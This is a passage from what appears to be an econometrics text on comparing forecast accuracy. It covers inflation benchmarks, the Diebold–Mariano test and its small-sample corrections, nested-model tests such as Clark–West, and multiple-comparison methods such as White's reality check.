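Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2018), in *Predicting Inflation*, reach a compatible result with an even simpler rule. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with two benchmarks over the 59 quarters from the third quarter of 1995 to the first quarter of 2010. The no-change forecast is the latest quarterly CPI inflation rate, and what they call the probabilistic no-change forecast is the median of the 20 latest quarterly rates. Both benchmarks used only the data vintages available at the time. The table shows the MAE in percentage points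 for quarterly inflation at an annual rate.

| Forecast | Current quarter | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Three quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Median of last 20 quarters | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Latest quarterly rate | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

Four quarters ahead, the survey's error is 27 percent smaller than the plain no-change forecast's, but no smaller than the 20-quarter median's. The survey clearly beats both only for the current quarter, when the panel already has some monthly data and other news.

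The plain no-change forecast did badly partly because an extreme quarter adds to its error twice. When prices fell at an annual rate of 9.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2008, the forecast first missed the fall and then projected it into 2009. From 2006 to early 2010, its error four quarters ahead was 3.72 points, against 2.45 for the survey and 2.55 for the 20-quarter median. In the calmer years from 1995 to 2000, it had beaten the survey at horizons of two and three quarters. A long-run median works well while inflation fluctuates around a stable level, as it did for most of this window, but it would have done very badly in the 1970s.

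### Simple benchmarks since 2021

Inflation after the pandemic tested this reliance on a stable level. Consumer prices rose 1.4 percent in the twelve months to December 2020. The table shows how much they rose in each of the next four years, and the errors of three simple rules: repeat last year's rate, always forecast 2 percent, and take the midpoint of the two. The midpoint is a crude stand-in for a forecast in which inflation gradually returns to a long-run level.

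| Twelve months to December | CPI inflation | Error of last year's rate | Error of constant 2 percent | Error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 3.4 | −3.1 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 2024 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| RMSE | | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Every rule and survey missed the surge of 2021. Professional forecasters began that year expecting inflation of a little over 2 percent, which was almost five points too low. The forecast that repeats last year's rate was nearly right for 2022, when inflation stayed high, but far too high for 2023, when it fell. The constant forecast was too low every year, and bias accounts for almost three-quarters of its MSFE. Before the pandemic, a constant forecast could do very well. For core consumer inflation from 1995 to 2007, Diron and Mojon found that a constant 2 percent beat both the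 autoregression and the four-quarter average two years ahead, although they chose the 2 percent with hindsight.

The midpoint has the lowest RMSE of the three, but that ranking is based on four forecasts, and 2021 alone accounts for at least three-quarters of the squared error for both the midpoint and last year's rate. Weak benchmarks are also easy to beat in these years. A model with an RMSE of 2.5 points would have a relative MSFE of 0.60 against last year's rate, lower than any in the tables above, even though its RMSE would be higher than the autoregression's in 1970–1983.

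## Testing whether a difference in accuracy could be luck

A fifth forecast could reverse a ranking based on four. Rankings based on longer records are more stable, but chance still affects them. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and one derived from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The survey has the lower MSFE, 1.80 against 1.92. That difference could be luck, because even two forecasts that are equally accurate in the long run would almost never have identical MSFEs over a particular stretch of quarters.

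### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard way to check for luck is a test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The researcher first computes the loss differential, the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each quarter:

$$d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t}).$$

If the survey misses by 1 point and the bond-based forecast by 2, the squared-loss differential for that quarter is 1 − 4 = −3. The average of these values, $\bar d$, is the gap between the two MSFEs, here −0.12. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the true mean of $d_t$ is zero. Comparing two forecasts therefore comes down to an ordinary t-test of whether the mean of one series is zero:

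$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{se}(\bar d)}.$$

When the true mean is zero and the window is long, this statistic follows a standard normal distribution. A researcher who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm rejects equal accuracy if the statistic lies outside ±1.96.

Diebold's example does not include a standard error, so suppose the window has 152 quarters and $d_t$ has a standard deviation of 1.6 and is uncorrelated across quarters. Two normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.9 would produce a standard deviation of about that size. The standard error is then 1.6/√152 = 0.13 and the statistic is −0.92. Two equally accurate forecasts would show a gap at least this large in more than a third of such samples, so the survey's lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

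The test needs only the forecast errors, so it works for surveys and market prices as well as for models. Diebold stresses that it compares forecasts, not the models behind them. Using it to compare estimated models is more complicated, especially when the models are nested, meaning one is a special case of the other.

The test assumes only that the loss differential is covariance stationary. Its mean and variance must be finite and the same in every quarter, and the covariance between two quarters must depend only on how far apart they are. Diebold concedes that no economic series satisfies this exactly but thinks it is often a good approximation. One reason is that the same disturbance may raise the losses of both forecasts. If the losses are $x_t + \varepsilon_{1t}$ and $x_t + \varepsilon_{2t}$, the shared part $x_t$ drops out of the difference, however much it varies. Diebold also notes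 that researchers can check the assumption by plotting the loss differential and testing it for trends and breaks.

The disturbance cancels only if it adds the same amount to both losses. If both errors double, the gap between their squares quadruples. In Stock and Watson's study, the autoregression's MSFE for GDP price inflation fell from about 3.6 in 1970–1983 to about 0.4 in 1984–2004, so the loss differentials probably became much less variable too. In a test on the whole period, the early quarters would dominate both the average differential and its standard error.

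### Why overlapping forecasts carry less information

If the quarterly values of $d_t$ were uncorrelated, the variance of their average would be $\gamma_0/N$, where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $N$ is the number of forecasts. When they are correlated, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\gamma_1 + 2\gamma_2 + \dots\right),$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between values $j$ quarters apart. The sum in brackets is the long-run variance. If the covariances are positive, each new quarter partly repeats what the previous ones showed. A researcher who ignores this gets a standard error that is too small and a test statistic that is too large.

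Forecasts for several quarters ahead nearly always have this problem, because the periods they cover overlap. A window of 152 quarters contains only about a dozen separate 12-quarter periods.

Suppose, for example, that the correlation between loss differentials falls in a straight line from 11/12 for forecasts one quarter apart to zero for those 12 quarters apart. The long-run variance is then 12 times $\gamma_0$, so 152 forecasts measure the average difference in accuracy about as precisely as 13 independent ones would. A test statistic of 3.0 calculated without allowing for the correlation would fall to 0.87 once it was included.

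Diebold and Mariano's original method estimates the long-run variance by adding $\gamma_0$ and twice the sum of the first $h-1$ covariances, where $h$ is the horizon, because the errors of the best possible $h$-quarter forecast are uncorrelated once they are $h$ or more quarters apart. Real forecasts are worse than the best possible, and benchmarks are often much worse, so their errors can stay correlated for longer.

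Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, compared, for example, the survey's forecasts of current-quarter unemployment with a no-change forecast over 2007–2016. At this horizon the original method includes no covariances, and it gives a statistic of 2.83 in favour of the survey. However, the loss differential has a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next, mainly because the no-change forecast was repeatedly too low while unemployment rose and then too high while it fell. When Coroneo and Iacone allowed for this correlation, the statistic dropped to 1.81.

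### Corrections for short windows

The estimated long-run variance tends to be too small in short samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997 to multiply the Diebold–Mariano statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/N}{N}}$$

and to compare the result with a t-distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal. For 152 forecasts at a 12-quarter horizon, the top of the fraction is 152 + 1 − 24 + 132/152 = 129.87. Dividing by 152 gives 0.854, whose square root is 0.92. A statistic of 2.10 becomes 1.94, which is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. For one-quarter forecasts the factor is 0.997 and changes almost nothing. The correction remains common practice, and Agyekum and Obese applied it to their 200 or so monthly forecasts.

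If the estimated variance is negative, the statistic can't be computed even with a correction factor, because it requires the square root of that variance. A true variance cannot be negative, but an estimate that adds up only some of the covariances can be. For example, the loss differentials 1, −1, 1 and −1 have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Their estimated covariance one quarter apart is the sum of the three products of adjacent values, −3, divided by 4, or −0.75. For a two-quarter horizon, the original method gives 1 + 2 × (−0.75) = −0.5.

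Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often the estimated long-run variance is negative. In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead with uncorrelated errors, the estimate was negative in 42 percent of samples with 8 forecasts, 22 percent with 16, and 2 percent with 64. They also modelled a published study of euro-area inflation that had 21 forecasts at a 12-quarter horizon, and found that about a third of the estimates were negative. Negative estimates are rare in a long window, but can become common again when a researcher splits the window into short periods.

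Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and so counts as a rejection. Harvey and colleagues found that this rule rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy in up to 47 percent of samples when the intended rate was 10 percent. Counting negative estimates as non-rejections kept the rate to at most about 16 percent. For forecasts more than one step ahead, they preferred a test by Coroneo and Iacone, whose false rejection rate stayed below 12 percent with 16 or more forecasts. For one-step forecasts, they recommended the 1997 correction, which controlled false rejections well and detected true differences more often.

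Coroneo and Iacone's tests use fixed-smoothing critical values, which are larger than conventional ones to allow for noise in the estimated long-run variance. Conventional theory treats this estimate as exact, but in a short window it is very noisy. The estimate is in the denominator of the test statistic, so its noise makes the statistic take extreme values more often than a normal variable does.

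In one version the researcher adds up covariances with weights that fall steadily to zero at lag $M$, which also guarantees that the estimate cannot be negative. The critical value then depends on $b = M/N$. At the 5 percent level it is

$$1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3.$$

With 152 forecasts and $M = 12$, $b$ is 0.079 and the critical value is 2.20 instead of 1.96. With 40 forecasts and $M = 6$, the critical value is 2.41.

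Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated thousands of samples in which two forecasts were equally accurate and counted how often each test wrongly found a difference. The table gives these error rates, which should be 5 percent, for 75 forecasts.

| Test | One step ahead | Three steps ahead | Twelve steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
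| Fixed-smoothing critical values | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

All three tests are reliable one step ahead. At twelve steps, the 1997 correction removes only about half of the excess false alarms, while the fixed-smoothing test removes nearly all of them.

The choice of test can change conclusions about real forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone tested the survey against the no-change forecast for output deflator inflation, the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate. The table shows their test statistics for the current quarter and four quarters ahead. A positive number favours the survey.

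| | 1987–2016, original | 1987–2016, fixed-smoothing | 2007–2016, original | 2007–2016, fixed-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *5 percent critical value* | *1.96* | *2.21* | *1.96* | *2.41* |
| Inflation, current quarter | 3.99 | 2.81 | 3.66 | 2.75 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 2.46 | 2.54 | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| Unemployment, current quarter | 3.84 | 2.37 | 2.83 | 1.81 |
| Unemployment, four quarters ahead | 2.27 | 2.46 | 2.19 | 2.42 |
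| Treasury bill, current quarter | 5.05 | 3.84 | 1.68 | 1.33 |
| Treasury bill, four quarters ahead | 1.76 | 1.96 | −0.47 | −0.46 |

Over the full 120 quarters, both methods lead to the same conclusion in every row. Over the last 40, two of the survey's four significant leads are not significant under the fixed-smoothing test, and a third is significant by a margin of 0.01. The survey's lead for the Treasury bill rate is also much smaller in the last decade, probably because the Federal Reserve held short-term rates near zero for most of it, which made "no change" a very good forecast.

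The researcher still has to choose $M$. A larger value gives better protection against false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect, so Shin and Schor recommend repeating the test over a range of values. The advantage of the survey's four-quarter unemployment forecasts was significant at every value they tried for 1987–1996, but only at $M = 1$ for 1997–2006. Setting $M = 1$ ignores correlation between quarters, so the later result is weak evidence of an advantage.

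### How large a gain a window can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Power rises with the size of the difference and the length of the window, and it falls when the loss differential is noisy or strongly correlated over time. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A difference of 1.96 standard errors, equal to the critical value, would be detected only about half the time, and the other 0.84 raises that chance to 80 percent.

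In the version of Diebold's example with 152 quarters and a standard error of 0.13, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is 0.36, or about 20 percent of the MSFE. If the true gap were the observed 0.12, the test would detect it only 15 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 1,400 quarters, or 350 years. With 12-quarter forecasts and the straight-line correlation described above, the test could reliably detect a gap over the same window only if it were at least about two-thirds of the MSFE.

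*Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (Ashley, 2003) uses simulations to find how large an observed gain in accuracy must be to count as significant. The required gain depends on how strongly the two forecasts' errors are correlated with each other and how strongly each is correlated with its own previous value. The table converts Ashley's 5 percent thresholds into the smallest reduction in MSFE that would be significant.

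| Correlation between the two forecasts' errors | Correlation of each error with its previous value | 20 forecasts | 40 forecasts | 80 forecasts | 160 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

A given difference in accuracy is easier to detect when the rival forecasts make nearly the same errors, because most of the noise cancels. It is harder to detect when the errors are persistent, as they typically are at long horizons. Ashley concludes that it usually takes more than 100 forecasts for a 20 percent reduction in MSFE to be significant. A study would need even more to detect such a gain reliably, because a true gain exactly at the threshold of significance would produce a significant result only about half the time.

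Some of the gains discussed earlier look less secure by this standard. Stock and Watson (2007) found that the Phillips curve's MSFE for inflation over the next four quarters was 12 percent below the autoregression's in 1970–1983. That period has only 56 quarters, and the gain is smaller than every threshold in the table, even those for 160 forecasts.

Shin and Schor found equally low power in their simulations. They compared a forecast that is always zero with the average of the last 25 observations, in data for which zero was the better forecast. After they adjusted every test to give 5 percent false alarms, the tests detected the difference in only 5 to 13 percent of samples with 75 forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, which a quarterly study would need 250 years to collect, most of the tests detected it in 60 to 80 percent of samples. The true difference was small, about 3 percent of the MSFE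 one step ahead, but differences that small are common among good forecasting models. Fixed-smoothing tests did about as well as the conventional ones in this comparison, so they protected against false alarms with little loss of power.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) separately counts the cases in which the test finds a significant difference in favour of the worse forecast. Suppose the true gap is 0.12, as in Diebold's example, but the window has only 40 quarters, so the standard error is 0.25. An observed gap must then be at least 0.50 to be significant, about four times the true one. About one in ten of the significant results would favour the worse forecast.

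A large number of forecasts can also provide little evidence when the difference between two methods depends on rare events. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies intervals that the outcome should almost never leave, such as those that banks use to limit losses. The outcome falls outside an interval that is too narrow more often than it falls outside a good one, but if it has hardly ever fallen outside either, no valid test has much power to tell them apart. The Diebold–Mariano test nevertheless rejects more often than a valid test can, and the paper proves that these extra rejections are errors. In one simulation with 250 observations, the test favoured the narrower of two intervals in 12 percent of samples. Quarterly inflation forecasts have a milder form of this problem, because a few quarters, such as those of 1974 or 2021, can account for much of the difference between two methods.

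### Insignificant, equal and useful

Because power is so low, finding no significant difference between two forecasts does not show that they are equally good. In the 152-quarter version of Diebold's example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.37 to 0.13. The data are consistent with the survey being about 20 percent more accurate than the bond-based forecast or 7 percent less accurate. To support a claim that two forecasts are equally good, a researcher would need an interval that contains only differences too small to matter.

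A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Suppose two models forecast unemployment with RMSEs of 0.30 and 0.29 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.98. Over 152 quarters, if the errors are uncorrelated over time, the Diebold–Mariano statistic would be just over 2. The second model's advantage is significant, but an improvement of 0.01 points would not change any central bank's interest rate decision.

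Someone who must choose between two forecasts may not need a significant result. If there is no other reason, such as cost, to favour either, the one with the smaller past error is the better choice, even if its lead could well be luck. Many researchers instead keep the simpler model unless a more complex one beats it at the 5 percent level. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, warn that this may favour simple models too much. They note that choosing the model with the lower MSFE over a fixed share of the data works, in large samples, like choosing by the Akaike criterion. For one extra coefficient, that criterion amounts to a test at a level of almost 16 percent, and in large samples it selects models that forecast well. Adding a 5 percent test sets a stricter standard than good forecasting requires. That standard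 makes more sense for a researcher who wants to claim that one method is truly better.

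## Tests when the models are estimated, nested or numerous

The Diebold–Mariano test uses forecast errors without accounting for how the forecasts were made. If they came from a model, part of each error comes from estimating the model's coefficients on limited data. A researcher who compares a VAR with an autoregression may want to know whether unemployment and interest rates help to predict inflation at all, or whether the VAR, estimated on the data available, gives more accurate forecasts. The answers can differ, and each question needs its own test.

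### When estimation error drops out

Kenneth West showed in 1996 how estimating a model's coefficients affects tests of forecast accuracy. His theory concerns accuracy at the true coefficients, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Clark and McCracken (2010) explain in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* that the average loss still follows a normal distribution in large samples, but its variance has two extra parts. One comes from the errors in the estimated coefficients, and the other from the covariance between those errors and the forecast losses.

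The size of the extra parts depends on how the researcher estimates the model and on the ratio of the number of forecasts to the size of the first estimation sample. When this ratio is 1, the part due to coefficient errors has a weight of 1 if the researcher estimates only once, 0.67 with a rolling window and 0.61 with an expanding one. The weight shrinks towards zero as the ratio does.

Both parts vanish in the most common kind of comparison, where the researcher estimates by least squares and also scores by squared error. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise squared error, and a curve is flat near its minimum. For example, if the expected squared error is $1 + (b - 0.8)^2$, where $b$ is the coefficient and 0.8 its true value, an estimate that is off by 0.1 raises the expected loss by only 0.01. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test therefore works for estimated models in this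 case, as long as they are not nested.

This convenience disappears if the scoring rule differs from the estimation rule, such as when it penalises forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. Data revisions can also remove it, since Clark and McCracken find that coefficient errors add to the variance even under squared loss when early figures contain measurement error that later revisions correct.

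### Why the larger model starts behind

An autoregression for inflation is the inflation equation of a VAR with the coefficients on unemployment and the interest rate set to zero, so the VAR nests it. If those coefficients are zero, the two models have identical errors at the true coefficients. The loss differential is then zero in every quarter, so its variance is zero too. West's theory requires a positive variance, so it does not apply.

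The estimated models still give different forecasts, because the estimated coefficients on useless variables are almost never exactly zero. Let $f_1$ and $e_1$ be the forecast and error of the smaller model, and $f_2$ and $e_2$ those of the larger one. Since $e_2 = e_1 + (f_1 - f_2)$, squaring and rearranging gives

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2e_1(f_1 - f_2) - (f_1 - f_2)^2.$$

If the extra variables are useless, they don't predict the smaller model's error, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term is never positive. The larger model will therefore tend to have the higher MSFE, by an amount equal to the average squared gap between the two forecasts. For the larger model to have a significantly lower MSFE, its extra variables must improve the forecasts by more than enough to offset this amount.

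Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed adding the squared gap back. For each quarter the researcher computes

$$c = e_1^2 - \left[e_2^2 - (f_1 - f_2)^2\right],$$

and then tests whether the average of $c$ is above zero with an ordinary t-test. The test is one-sided, with a critical value of 1.282 at the 10 percent level and 1.645 at the 5 percent level. By the equation above, $c$ also equals $2e_1(f_2 - f_1)$. It is positive whenever the larger model moved the forecast in the direction in which the smaller model turned out to be wrong.

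The table works through four quarters of made-up inflation forecasts.

| Quarter | Outcome | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $e_1^2$ | $e_2^2$ | $(f_1-f_2)^2$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average | | | | 0.875 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

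The larger model's MSFE is 1.125, which is 29 percent higher than the smaller model's 0.875. The adjustment lowers the larger model's MSFE to 0.50, below the smaller model's, so the average of $c$ is positive. That average has a standard error of 0.55 and a t-statistic of 0.68, so four quarters give no real evidence either way.

In actual data the adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Clark and West forecast quarterly US GDP growth for 1985–2004 with an autoregression and with a larger model that added four lags of an index of economic activity, using a rolling window of 67 quarters. The MSFE was 3.89 for the autoregression and 3.93 for the larger model, so the index seemed to add nothing, and the unadjusted t-statistic was −0.09. But the average squared gap between the forecasts was 1.09, and the adjusted t-statistic was 2.07. For monthly stock returns, adding the dividend-price ratio made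 the forecasts look significantly worse, with an unadjusted t-statistic of −2.00. The adjusted statistic was 0.04, so the ratio had probably added only noise.

The exact distribution of these statistics is not normal. In 2001 Clark and McCracken derived it for nested models estimated by least squares and found that it depends on the number of extra coefficients, the ratio of forecasts to estimation data, and whether the window rolls or expands. They tabulated critical values for one-step forecasts whose errors have constant variance. Clark and West checked the normal critical value of 1.282 against those tables and found that the actual false-alarm rate is between 5 and 10 percent, rather than the intended 10 percent. In their simulations of one-step forecasts, the median rate was 8 percent with the adjustment and less than 1 percent without it.

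The adjusted test is less dependable at longer horizons. With 40 quarterly forecasts of growth over the next year, it wrongly rejected equal accuracy in about 15 percent of samples at the nominal 10 percent level, and it needed about 120 forecasts to bring that rate close to 10 percent. The usual alternative is a bootstrap, which obtains critical values by simulation. In Clark and McCracken's version, the researcher estimates the smaller model on the whole sample and uses it to generate thousands of artificial histories in which the extra variables are useless. The researcher then repeats the forecasting exercise on each history and rejects equal accuracy at the 10 percent level if the actual statistic is larger than 90 percent of the artificial ones.

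The theory assumes least squares and a separate equation for each horizon, so it does not strictly cover a Bayesian VAR that shrinks its coefficients and iterates one-quarter forecasts forward. Shrinkage also reduces the noise that puts a larger model at a disadvantage.

### Two meanings of "equally accurate"

In the GDP example, the activity index contained information about growth according to the adjusted test, but the model that used it forecast slightly worse. Both results can hold because the Clark–West test is for equal accuracy at the true coefficients, whereas a central bank choosing a forecast cares about equal accuracy at the estimated coefficients, including their errors.

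A simple case that McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, used in simulations shows how the two can part. Suppose a variable fluctuates around a constant mean $\mu$ with independent shocks of variance $\sigma^2$. One forecaster always predicts zero, and another predicts the average of the last $R$ observations. Their expected squared errors are

$$\text{zero: } \sigma^2 + \mu^2, \qquad \text{average: } \sigma^2 + \sigma^2/R.$$

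If the second forecaster knew the true mean, their forecast would be better whenever $\mu$ is not zero. Because they have to estimate the mean, their forecast is better only if $\mu^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2/R$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $R = 25$ observations, the two forecasts are equally accurate when $\mu$ is 0.2, and the forecaster who ignores the data does better when $\mu$ is 0.15.

Clark and McCracken examined this distinction using simulated data modelled on US core inflation and an index of economic activity. In each sample, they made 100 one-quarter-ahead forecasts with a rolling window of 100 quarters. The table gives the share of samples in which each version of the test rejected the null in favour of the larger model, at a nominal level of 10 percent.

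| True situation | Bootstrap for equal accuracy at the true coefficients | Bootstrap for equal accuracy as estimated | Normal critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index is useless | 10.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| The index helps just enough to offset its estimation noise | 28.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |

Each bootstrap falsely rejects the hypothesis it was designed to test close to 10 percent of the time. In the second row, the bootstrap for the true coefficients correctly detects that the index matters, but its 28.7 percent rejection rate is not evidence of better forecasts, because the two models forecast equally well.

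Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test whether forecasts made with estimated coefficients are equally accurate. They compare whole forecasting methods, including the estimation procedure and the window length. Their theory holds the window fixed while the number of forecasts grows without limit, so the estimated coefficients never converge to their true values. The remaining estimation error keeps the loss differential from collapsing to zero, even when the models are nested. An ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic with normal critical values is therefore enough. The approach also covers Bayesian and other methods, which makes it attractive for the models that macroeconomists now use.

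An expanding window undermines this argument. In the example with $\mu = 0.15$, predicting zero is more accurate than using the average of 25 observations, but the ranking reverses at about 44 observations and the average is more accurate by 100. As the sample grows, the methods are therefore equally accurate only near the point where the ranking reverses. If the extra variables are useless, their estimated coefficients in the larger model converge to zero and the original problem of a vanishing variance returns.

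Giacomini and White also allowed the fixed scheme, in which coefficients are estimated only once, but that part of the theory was wrong, at least for the test of average accuracy. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, so that predicting zero and averaging 25 observations are equally accurate on average, but the one sample used for estimation has a mean of 0.5. The second method then always predicts 0.5, with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + 0.09$ against $\sigma^2 + 0.04$ for zero. Adding forecasts only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) uses an example of this kind to prove that the statistic grows without limit even though the hypothesis is true. Under the fixed scheme, the test can still compare two particular fitted equations, but not the methods that produced them.

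Rolling estimation avoids this problem, but neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so estimation errors persist from one forecast to the next. McCracken's 2019 simulations show that even one-step loss differentials can be correlated up to $R - 1$ periods apart. With the 80-quarter window that Clark used for real-time density forecasts, that is 79 quarters, far more than a test with a few covariances can capture. In the simulations, the nominal 5 percent test rejected a true null 3 to 9 percent of the time one step ahead and up to 20 percent of the time at longer horizons in small samples.

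Giacomini and White also propose a test of a stricter hypothesis, that no information available at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. Under squared loss, this requires the expected outcome to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts in every period. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this cannot hold with rolling estimation. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed an exception, but only by tailoring the artificial data to the length of the window. McCracken also imagines three banks forecasting inflation. The halfway condition cannot hold both between the first and second banks and between the first and third unless the second and third always agree. Because the hypothesis is almost never true, rejecting it gives little guidance on which forecast to use.

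Researchers who use expanding windows often still report Giacomini–White p-values, with a warning. In *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, for example, Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025) forecast US output, prices and a credit spread from 1975 onward, re-estimating on a sample that begins in 1875. They call their p-values "only indicative" because the theory requires a rolling window. Barely significant results in such studies deserve little weight.

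Some newer tests permit expanding windows. Clark and McCracken have a bootstrap that tests whether forecasts are equally accurate when made with estimated coefficients, but it applies to linear models estimated by least squares. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small amount of random noise to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. The noise is negligible unless the variance of the loss differential is close to zero, in which case it dominates and keeps the statistic approximately normal. Their test compares accuracy at the true coefficients and also covers overlapping models, which share some variables but not others. For example, a Phillips curve with unemployment overlaps with one that uses output growth, and both reduce to the same autoregression if neither variable helps forecast inflation.

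### One hundred and twenty comparisons

Forecasting three variables at four horizons with ten models gives 120 comparisons with the benchmark. If every model were exactly as accurate as the benchmark, tests at the 5 percent level would produce about six significant results. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 99.8 percent. Real comparisons are correlated, which lowers this figure, but a single significant entry in a large table is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy.

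The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 120 tests, each would need a p-value below 0.0004, or a t-statistic of about 3.5. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods are stricter than necessary because they don't account for rival models' tendency to make the same mistakes.

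Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, takes the correlation into account. Its null hypothesis is that no model in the list has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. For each model, average the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss. A positive average means that the model did better.
2. Take the largest of these averages. This is the lead of the best model.
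3. Draw blocks of consecutive quarters at random from the record, with repetition, until they make up an artificial record of the original length. Use the same quarters for every model, which preserves the correlation between models, while the blocks preserve most of the correlation over time.
4. Recompute every model's average on the artificial record, subtract its original average, and keep the largest result. The subtraction makes every model equal to the benchmark, so what remains is the lead that luck alone gives the best of them.
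5. Repeat the draw perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of lucky leads at least as large as the actual one.

Suppose the best of ten models beats the benchmark by 0.12. Tested alone, it might have a p-value of 0.03. But if the best of the ten gains at least 0.12 by luck in 230 of 1,000 artificial records, the reality check gives a p-value of 0.23.

A poor model with very volatile errors can spoil this calculation. Step 4 treats it as equal to the benchmark, so its volatility produces large leads by chance, which hide a good model's real lead. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability (SPA) divides each average by its standard error, so that volatile models no longer dominate. It also stops treating clearly inferior models as equal to the benchmark. With 185 forecasts, a model more than about 1.8 standard errors behind the benchmark keeps its deficit in the artificial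 records, so it rarely comes out best.

The model confidence set, which Hansen later developed with Asger Lunde and James Nason, needs no benchmark. The researcher starts with all the models and tests whether they have the same expected loss, again using a bootstrap. If the test rejects, the researcher removes the model with the worst standardised performance and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, a 90 percent set contains the best model at least 90 percent of the time. A large set does not show that its members are equally good, because failing to reject equal expected loss does not prove it.

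The reality check and the SPA test rely on West's theory, so Clark and McCracken recommend them only for non-nested models. That excludes the common case of testing an autoregression against ten VARs that all contain it. Corradi and colleagues offer a version of the SPA test with added noise for that case.

Nested models have some protection against a lucky win, because each extra coefficient adds noise to the forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann measured this by simulation in *Comment*, a reply to Diebold. They set a margin by which a useless four-variable model would beat the true model in sample 5 percent of the time. To reach that margin as often on new data, a researcher would have to pick the best of 4,845 such models. They add that the Clark–West adjustment weakens this protection, because it compensates large models for this noise. Trying several dates for the split between estimation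 and evaluation is also a form of search, and it can more than quadruple a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

### Ten models for unemployment

*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), which describes free forecasting software, also measures how well different rules guard against false discoveries. The software fitted ten models, from linear regression to neural networks, to artificial series of 300 months and tested them on the last 60. Some series were random walks, for which the latest value is the best possible forecast, so a model can beat it only by luck. One set of random walks came with unrelated but stable predictors and the other with predictors that were random walks themselves. In the remaining series, a predictor explained 5 percent (weak signal) or 30 percent (strong signal) of the monthly change. The table shows the number of successes under each rule in 100 series of each kind.

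| Rule for declaring success | Random walk, stable predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten on the test data beats the benchmark | 32% | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Model chosen on earlier data beats the benchmark | 25% | 21% | 41% | 81% |
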